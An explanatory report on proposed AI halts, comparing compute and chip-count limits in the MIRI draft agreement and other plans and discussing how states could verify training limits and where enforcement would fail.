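# How Much Computing an AI Halt Would Still Permit, and What It Takes to Verify the Limit

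## What an AI halt would stop and what it would leave running

An AI halt is an agreement or law that stops general AI capability from advancing further, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe the aim as stopping that advance worldwide. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group whose staff argue for a halt and have written several of the most detailed plans for one.

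Most published plans for an AI halt would stop only some AI work. Under the usual plan, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) outlines, states would prohibit training above a stated amount of computing, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings, track newly made chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let people go on running existing systems. A halt of this kind therefore has a permitted-compute floor, an amount of computing up to which AI work stays lawful, with some of that work supervised and some not. The questions are how high to set that floor and whether anyone could verify compliance.

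### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". To train the model, a developer runs data through it, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The first and largest training run, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on a particular task or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and it does not change the parameters.

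"Compute" is the usual word for the amount of arithmetic all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the relation between the two:

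compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

The NVIDIA H100, the data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick in this field, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.6×10^22 FLOP in a year (9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 3.15×10^7 seconds). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, which would take one H100 some 2,400 years. Meta used 16,384 of them, which would take about eight weeks at the same utilisation.

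The same figure can also be calculated from the model instead of the machines. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a model takes about two operations per active parameter. Training adds a backward pass that takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so total training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training uses only about three times as much compute per token. The main difference is that a developer pushes trillions of tokens through the model in one concentrated run, while each user needs only a few thousand at a time. Barnett notes that a model whose training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips can afterwards run on a handful. Across hundreds of millions of users, inference can still use far more compute than training. A rule about large training runs affects only a few companies, whereas one about inference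 would affect nearly everyone.

There is less agreement on what to count in the total than on the formula. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) tell developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data (training material produced by another model), but to exclude evaluations and failed experiments. They accept estimates that are off by up to 30%. Erben and colleagues lean towards excluding synthetic data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text, though they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists it as something to count. The choice affects who has to notify a regulator in Europe, and under a halt it could determine whether a training run is legal.

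### A limit on operations and a limit on chips

A halt can cap the total operations in one training run and the chips that anyone may hold without monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called the MIRI draft from here on, does both. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and lets people hold the equivalent of up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. The 10^24 figure is a prohibition limit, above which an activity is banned, and the 10^22 figure is a monitoring limit, above which it must be declared and supervised.

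The cap on operations expresses the purpose of the halt, but it can't be enforced on its own, because an inspector who doesn't know where the chips are can't count the operations they perform. Chips are easier to track than operations because they are physical objects that somebody made, sold and plugged in. By the formula above, if the number of chips and their speed are fixed, a violator can only perform more operations by running them for longer. Ten H100s at 50% utilisation would take more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or more than three with 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed. Developers of leading models usually finish a run in two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a general belief that runs longer than a year are unlikely. Scher and colleagues justify the chip limit on the grounds that it makes an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware too slow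 to be worth attempting.

Larger groups of chips go into declared facilities, where inspectors can use chip-use verification, which means methods for learning what kind of work a chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such method, compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything the chips have done. Verifiers check the register, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned run. Under the chip limit, then, a group of chips is either too small to break the rule in any reasonable time or has its computing counted. The counting also requires a limit on operations, so that verifiers have something to compare the total with.

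### Why the proposals leave some computing lawful

One problem with a limit of zero is that ordinary people would break it without noticing. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad because it could include spellcheckers and image recognition. Under a zero limit, a student fitting a small neural network on a laptop would be violating an international agreement. Scher and colleagues set their monitoring limit high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked. Barnett and colleagues also hope to exempt consumer machines, but say this might have to change if dangerous models had already spread or had become very cheap to train.

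The hardware is also hard to classify. AI runs largely on graphics processing units, which are also used for video games and scientific computing. Scher and colleagues say no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they measure a cluster's total speed rather than going by its label. US export officials had the same problem and had to revise their first definition of a controlled AI chip, according to Scher and Thiergart. Some military and intelligence data centres would exceed the chip limit even though they do no AI work.

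No government can recall the copies of AI models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training took more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. The largest of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. A government can still hope to prevent large modifications to these models, so the MIRI draft puts a separate limit on post-training. Barnett adds that even an unreleased model is hard to get rid of, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves checkpoints along the way, and nobody has a method for proving to a rival state that every copy is gone.

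The remaining reasons for leaving existing AI services running concern what people would lose. These services are useful, and Barnett expects restraint to feel more burdensome as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on them. A halt that leaves them running would sacrifice less and win support more easily. Scher and colleagues also use continued access as an inducement to join. Member countries may keep and use AI chips under supervision, while countries that stay out may not buy them. Narrow tools for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars bring benefits without, in their view, advancing general capability, so the draft allows named exceptions that let such work exceed a limit or gain approval more easily.

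Any drafter has to accept that laptops and downloaded weights already exist, but the case for keeping services running depends on a judgement that running today's models is safe, and that judgement can go out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have become far more capable since then. Barnett, writing a year later, counts the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could leave governments unable to choose restraint. If a model that existed before the halt could do good AI research, unrestricted inference would let progress continue without a large training run, at least until someone wanted to train the next model.

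### A very low threshold

With all those permissions in place, a practical halt is a threshold regime with a very low threshold. A threshold regime lets AI development continue but imposes duties or bans above a stated amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as potentially posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The MIRI prohibition limit is one-tenth of that amount, and training above it would be banned. Barnett and colleagues also outline a plan that is not a threshold regime, a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which rests on the possibility that the world has not yet built enough hardware for dangerous AI. This plan would leave even more running because it need not regulate any training run.

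Changing the level also changes what the threshold has to do. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced current models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A halt needs something closer to the use Erben and colleagues advise against, because it is meant to keep capability from rising past a certain point. The consequences of error also differ. A company does some unnecessary testing when the EU's threshold catches a harmless model, but there may be no later check on a dangerous model that a halt's limit permits.

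Hidden hardware is probably the worst of the familiar problems with enforcing a threshold when the threshold is low. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as the threshold falls, the search for undeclared facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100) remain mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately concealing them, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain more effective as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

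A violator may also not need a large site, because distributed training spreads one run over clusters in different places. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to cheat could easily afford this even if the split raised the cost by 30%. Since each site could stay below the chip limit while contributing to a larger run, the limit has to be well below the size of the run it is meant to prevent.

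Inside the monitored buildings, inspectors have to tell permitted work from banned work on chips that can do either. Scher and Thiergart would like chips that can only perform inference, but they think this may be effectively impossible against a capable state, which could shift the missing operations to other chips or approximate them. Exemptions for safety work or medicine would raise a related problem, because someone would have to decide which projects qualify and where the exempt activity ends. Erben and colleagues advise including even safety-oriented training in the compute count, because techniques meant to make a model safer often make it more capable as well.

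Finally, a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a limit of T allows models that would have required T × g^t at the start. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. At the low end, a limit of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent after two years to one of 9×10^24, close to the EU's present threshold. At the high end, it is equivalent to 3.6×10^27, nearly a hundred times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. With estimates that far apart, it is hard to say how long any limit would remain effective. Scher and colleagues propose restricting AI research and letting the agreement's technical body lower the limits, but each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

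## The MIRI draft agreement's limits on training

Article IV of the MIRI draft requires member states to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need inspectors' approval first, and anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Models that exist when the agreement takes effect may stay in use, however much compute went into them. Scher and colleagues first published these limits in November 2025 and kept them when they revised the draft.

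MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which appeared alongside the draft, estimates that a run at the top limit would cost around a million dollars, which is cheap by the AI industry's standards. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on what the cloud company CoreWeave charged in October 2025 to rent B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip than the H100. Cost is proportional to compute, so the smaller sums in the table follow from the million-dollar figure. The times assume 16 H100s, the most that anyone may hold without monitoring, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

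| Type of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 days | Up to $10,000 |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and written approval | 7 days to 2 years | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days | More than $100,000 |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years | More than $1 million |

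Sixteen chips are a slow way to train a model. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, which shows what size of model each band allows. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6×10^21 FLOP and needs no permission. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4×10^22 FLOP and requires approval. Training one with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP and would be illegal.

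### What counts towards a limit

An earlier treaty text gives more detailed counting rules. It is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Developers must count the operations they perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Since chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a developer might otherwise argue that each 8-bit operation should count as only half an operation. A training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings, if they update the model's parameters.

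The draft agreement treats any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP per run. Otherwise a company could take a model already trained with 10^25 FLOP and continue its pre-training for another 10^24. The post-training limit is about 0.25% of the original training compute for Llama 3.1 405B and about 3% for DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP.

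Some important post-training has probably exceeded the draft agreement's post-training limit. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, which works through intermediate steps before answering, by training DeepSeek-V3 further. R1's training is estimated to have used about 4×10^24 FLOP in total. The rounded estimates for R1 and V3 are too coarse to subtract exactly, but they suggest that the extra training used several times the limit.

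Article IV applies the limit to each run, which could let a developer exceed it through successive runs on the same model. Ten post-training runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, for example, would total almost 10^23 without anyone's approval. Negotiators would probably want a rule that counts such runs together.

### How a supervised training run would work

Suppose a university wants to train the 7-billion-parameter model described above. Its government must first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent technical staff. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. The staff may examine the data under supervision, either at the site or through a secure system, and a log records their access. They may also ask for other documents. If the university does not let them see enough of the data, they can refuse the run for that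 reason alone.

Developers often adjust a training run partway through, for instance by changing the learning rate, which sets how much each step alters the model. The technical body therefore approves a set of small changes in advance, and the university reports any it makes.

Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the building that houses the chips. Training cannot start until both countries' inspectors approve it in writing, and either side can refuse or require changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only permitted techniques. They may not remove data or storage devices.

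Once training starts, the technical body may monitor it and ask for the final model and checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). It can test these at its own facilities or in a monitored data centre. Other countries do not get access to the model unless its owner agrees. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of similar runs, until it considers them safe to continue. A government that discovers a run above the legal limits must report and stop it, and the developer may resume only with the technical body's approval.

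One version of the draft's commentary says that runs in this band must be reported but don't need approval, which contradicts the article. The revised commentary omits that sentence, and the 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues says that the authorities must approve these runs.

The agreement's list of permitted techniques, called the AI Technique Whitelist, is meant to stop better methods from making the compute limit obsolete. Developers may use algorithms from before the agreement. If inspectors find a newer one in the training code for an approved run, MIRI expects them to treat it as evidence that somebody has broken the agreement's separate ban on certain AI research. The ban also applies to runs below 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors don't read the code for those. Somebody could therefore develop a new technique in small runs and risk discovery only when scaling it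 up under supervision.

Inspectors would also have to recognise new techniques. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It broadly defines the methods behind advanced models to include the design of the network, the choice and generation of data, and the way developers divide work among chips. AI engineers routinely make small changes to any of these. A strict whitelist could delay ordinary work, while a loose one could allow many small improvements that add up.

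The approval procedure would also give the United States and China a great deal of power over other members. Under Article IV, either could block a medium-sized training run in any member country without giving a reason. The technical body must also share what it learns about declared runs with both governments. A company in India or France would have to trust the governments of its two largest competitors not to misuse its training methods. The ban on removing data offers some protection, but inspectors could still remember what they saw. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider the risk worth taking.

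### Who may change the limits

The technical body can propose new limits through its Director-General, whom the Executive Council appoints for four years and can dismiss. The council sets the agreement's overall policy, and its first members are the United States and China. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions, so a lasting change to the limits needs the consent of both.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a compute limit immediately. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Speed matters because a thousand H100s could complete a run at the top limit in less than two weeks, probably well before two governments had finished negotiating.

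Much of the evidence for changing the limits would come from the supervised runs. By testing models trained with known amounts of compute, the technical body could learn how capable a model can be made with a given amount, and whether that capability is rising despite the research ban. If the tests showed a sharp rise, the Director-General could lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but an objection from the United States or China would return it to 10^24 a month later. Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it makes the agreement hard to weaken under short-term pressure. But it makes the limits equally hard to tighten permanently, and they would need regular tightening to keep the same level of protection as methods improve.

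### Why the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because a model with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute. It should become a more reliable guide under the agreement if the research ban slows improvements in data and algorithms.

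Choosing the number is harder, since nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The main forecasting tool is the scaling law, an equation fitted to smaller training runs that predicts how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute increases. MIRI points out that someone still has to work out which error rate corresponds to a dangerous ability. Benchmarks might connect the two, but they often differ from real work. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are currently changing. If a halt stopped progress in both, forecasts might become much better, and later negotiators would then have better evidence than those who set the first limit.

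Scher and colleagues had no usable forecast, so they based the limits on the record of existing models. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had appeared harmless. The 10^24 FLOP ban is somewhat below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale under the draft. All three were near the state of the art in 2025, but MIRI did not think that even the most advanced models of the time posed the kind of danger the agreement is meant to address.

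Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what people have already built. The comparison supports a low limit, but the draft is more lenient than the treaty because nobody has to scrap an existing model. Existing models would remain the most capable in the world, and the limit would only keep new ones from overtaking them.

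MIRI calls these limits a gamble. It bets that nobody could use 10^24 FLOP to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. It also bets that 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times less, would not be enough even with new ideas from illegal research carried out afterwards.

The case for a low limit is that the danger may be near. MIRI noted in November 2025 that AI companies could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. A limit that is too low would deprive people of the benefits of better models, and MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of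 catastrophe. Its argument for a low limit depends on the view that losing those benefits would be much less bad than an irreversible catastrophe.

MIRI set the training ban below the compute used for existing models partly to allow for algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect, which it expected to happen one to two years after it published the limits. More than a year has now passed, and no agreement is in force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-R1 falls to the ban's threshold in about fifteen months. At twentyfold a year, the rough expectation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, this takes less than six months. An agreement signed today with the original limits would have much less margin than its drafters intended, and possibly none.

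Another difficulty is that nobody has established what existing models can do. In a forum comment, Scher, the draft's lead author, considers the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the models' original pre-training compute, could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. He expects most people concerned about AI risk to think the claim false, but knows of no way to disprove it. Developers replace models so quickly that they never find out how much any one of them could improve with better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software. By his account, the last models that researchers explored thoroughly were the BERT family of language models, which dates from 2018.

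The post-training limit would block part of that scenario. A tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8×10^24 FLOP, or 38 times what the draft allows in one post-training run. But better prompts and supporting software would remain legal because they do not change the model's parameters, and during a long halt thousands of people would have time to look for them. Scher thinks it plausible that such work could let current models automate almost all of today's AI research without any new pre-training. If he is right, a ban on new training at any level would leave much of the risk in place.

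More computing at the time of use could also make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project from MIRI's fellowship programme, tested this against the draft's three limits by comparing benchmark scores with the number of tokens that models generated. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times the compute reached with 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold cut in training requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), although these two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. For a given amount of training, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every level of inference.

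These results suggest that extra inference weakens a training limit without making it useless. Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about developers using inference to write training data. A strong model can spend a long time producing good worked solutions, and a new model of similar size can then learn from them. Such data is quickly becoming cheaper, as the cost of running one broad set of AI benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. The study could not establish whether companies were already improving models in repeated cycles of this kind. Under the draft, the computing an older model used to write text beforehand would probably not count towards the new model's total, because writing text does not optimise any parameters. Inspectors would see the data for a run above 10^22 FLOP and could object to it, but they would see nothing of a smaller run.

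### A limit set by danger or by what inspectors can detect

The limits could instead depend on what inspectors can detect. This approach favours a higher limit because, as MIRI points out, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI gave this approach little weight. It considers the training limits "somewhat monitorable" when combined with the 16-chip limit, but admits that inspectors probably could not enforce the chip limit reliably.

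A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that intelligence services could expect to find, would perform about 8.6×10^25 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. If negotiators banned only training that needs a site too large to hide, they would have to set the limit close to 10^26 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and nearly a hundred times the level at which the draft bans training, so anyone who shares MIRI's fears would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

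The calculation applies only to hidden sites. Inspectors have a much better chance of enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or even 10^22, in a declared data centre. Most companies would also obey a law they could secretly break, because their staff might report them and they have assets to lose. A limit too low for inspectors to detect every violation would still stop most of the training that would otherwise take place. It would do much less to reassure the United States and China that each other had no secret project, and the agreement depends on that reassurance.

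The right limit also depends on the purpose of the halt. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might want a limit so low that no new model surpasses the existing ones, because even a modest improvement could eliminate jobs. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and would accept some progress beyond the present frontier if it knew how much was safe. Because it does not know, it recommends staying below the frontier. The two aims lead to similar limits for now, but they could diverge if better evidence showed that a higher limit was safe.

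When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one commenter warned that the limits would look extreme compared with existing law. The EU's threshold is ten times the level the draft would ban, and the threshold in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, is a hundred times that level. The commenter suspected legislators had based those figures on political feasibility rather than safety analysis. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed and said the post had concentrated on safety.

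Another commenter on MIRI's post objected to relying on a compute limit at all, because they thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 28 hours at its full 16-bit speed, and a good gaming computer might need a week or two. Enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on it.

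Nobody replied directly to the objection in the discussion, but Scher and colleagues partly concede it in the draft's commentary. They expect that without a ban on research, improving algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They observe that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. They accept that the agreement would fail if a different approach to AI succeeded with little compute. They propose restricting research that could lead to either outcome, and hope to do so by tracking a fairly small number of specialists, but they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

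If 10^20 FLOP is already enough with methods that people know today, neither the draft's limits nor a limit of zero would offer much protection, because the necessary hardware is in millions of homes. If the requirement is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the draft's limits could prevent a catastrophe that present laws would allow. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The possibility of a very low requirement is a reason to have other safeguards and not to treat compliance with the limit as proof of safety, but it is a weak reason to give up the limit. The objection would be much stronger if enforcing the limit used up the money and political support that other safeguards need, which the commenter did not discuss.

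## Three proposals with higher limits and a US bill that bans by capability

Three other plans for stopping or limiting AI would start the ban at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, ten or a thousand times the MIRI draft's 10^24. A bill in the US Congress would instead ban AI systems based on what they can do, and uses a compute figure only to decide which projects must pause while a new regulator writes its rules. Some of these plans would stop nearly all work on larger models, while others would allow several more rounds of growth.

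### A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, enforced through the chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button". One of them works for the campaign group PauseAI, and most of the others are independent researchers. The Pause Button would let governments temporarily stop training above a critical amount of compute worldwide. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often use, with closer scrutiny for training that exceeds it. In another paper, Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the level at which the Pause Button's ban begins.

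A ban at that level would still allow large models. A developer could train one with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would train it in about three weeks, for roughly $9 million by MIRI's estimate of rental prices. The ban would have prevented Llama 3.1 405B, which took almost four times the limit, but not DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

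Al Ramiah and colleagues considered using tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger for a pause. They decided against it because a test can only cover dangers someone has thought of, and because they want to intervene before an uncontrollable system exists. Regulators can measure compute objectively, and existing laws refer to it.

Enforcement would begin at the chip factory. Governments would set production quotas and control exports of chips and chipmaking machines. A global registry would record where each chip went, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Once a chip was in use, its hardware could restrict it. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip stops working unless it holds a current licence from the regulator. Auditors would later search supply records and computing logs for violations, and governments could seize chips or fine the data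 centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and auditors check afterwards.

One proposed hardware control is a tamper-proof cap on operations. A cap inside each chip couldn't enforce a limit on training runs by itself. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 10,000 chips needs only 10^21 from each, and an H100 at 50% utilisation performs that many operations in 23 days of any work, including answering users' questions. Chips that shut down at 10^21 operations would be useless for ordinary business, but chips allowed many more could take part in a banned run.

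Another control, the fixed set, deals with this better because it limits which chips can work together at high speed. If the hardware allowed groups of at most 64 H100s, one group would need about ten years to perform 10^25 FLOP, or about five with 8-bit arithmetic. A developer might still try to join many groups through slower connections, so the regulator would also need to know who owned the chips and what they were running.

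Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention 10^20 FLOP/s as a common threshold for the speed of a whole cluster. This threshold would work poorly with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, because a cluster just below it, with about 100,000 H100s, would reach the ceiling in less than two and a half days at half its peak speed. A regulator who wanted every unmonitored cluster to need at least a year would have to monitor clusters of about 640 H100s or more.

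The ceiling would also have to fall as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it and have the power to act quickly. Although they reject ability tests as the trigger, they think the panel could use a broad set of tests to decide how far to move the ceiling. If a new model matched the previous best score with a quarter of the compute, for example, the panel could cut the ceiling from 10^25 to 2.5×10^24 FLOP. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

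If the panel lowered the ceiling to keep up with progress, the Pause Button would soon become about as strict as the MIRI draft. The ceiling would drop to 10^24 in about two years if compute requirements fell threefold a year, and in less than seven months if they fell sixtyfold a year. Inspectors would then be looking for much smaller clusters than at the start.

The hardware controls are also unfinished, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. Building them into every new chip would not cover the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, already exist. They warn that older chips lack built-in security. External devices that measure a chip's power use and network traffic might make up for this, but nobody knows whether they would work for every type of chip. For the first few years, a pause would therefore depend more on inspectors and sales records than on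 the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also find no method in the Pause Button plan for locating hidden data centres, a gap that matters most when the limit is low.

### Caps on processing speed

Two other plans set the training ban at 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2025) is by Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and several colleagues. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre wants to prevent the world from building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that equals human reasoning, and wants people to build other kinds of AI instead. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both plans let anyone train a model with less than 10^25 FLOP and require a licence between that level and 10^27.

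A run at the top of the licensed range would use 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and cost around a billion dollars at the prices MIRI used. Both plans start requiring permission at about the level where the Pause Button would start its ban. MIRI's prohibition limit is lower, in the range where neither plan requires permission.

Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of the hardware. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and bans anything faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* sets these limits at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

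Dividing a speed limit by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips it allows. For the upper limit in *A Narrow Path*, the H100's peak 16-bit speed gives:

10^19 ÷ (9.89×10^14) ≈ 10,100 H100-equivalents

If the regulator counted 8-bit operations in full, the limit would allow only half as many chips, so an agreement would have to specify the kind of arithmetic. The table below converts all four speed limits, using 16-bit arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, and the other power figures are in proportion. The last column assumes 50% utilisation.

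| Speed limit | Where it applies | H100-equivalents | Power | Compute in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence, *A Narrow Path* | About 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.6×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Licence, *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban, *A Narrow Path* | About 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.6×10^26 FLOP |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban, *Keep the Future Human* | About 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.6×10^27 FLOP |

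In *A Narrow Path*, the speed cap would restrict training much more than the cap of 10^27 FLOP. A site running at the maximum legal speed would need more than six years to perform 10^27 FLOP. In the four months that developers usually allow for a large run, it could perform about 5×10^25, not much more than Llama 3.1 405B took. A company that trained its models at one site would therefore have to stay close to the 2024 frontier, even though the 10^27 cap is 26 times higher.

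Aguirre's speed cap allows more computing. A site running at the limit could perform about 5×10^26 FLOP in four months and would reach the training cap in just under eight months. The training cap would therefore affect only developers willing to train for at least that long, since the speed cap would limit any shorter run.

All of this assumes that a run stays on one site. Two sites at Aguirre's limit could pass 10^27 FLOP in four months, and seven at the limit in *A Narrow Path* could do so in a year. A speed cap therefore works much better if it applies to all the chips a company can connect, rather than to each building. Otherwise developers would have a reason to build many medium-sized data centres and improve the software that links them, which would make the limit harder to enforce later.

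One practical advantage of the speed caps over MIRI's limits is that violations involve large sites. The ban in *A Narrow Path* begins at almost exactly the size below which undeclared sites become hard to find, and Aguirre's begins at ten times that size. Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

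The licence requirements would be harder to enforce. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A hidden site of 100 would need about eight months to perform 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which MIRI's ban begins. Miotti and Aguirre allow runs of that size without a licence, while MIRI would consider such a run a violation of the agreement's central rule.

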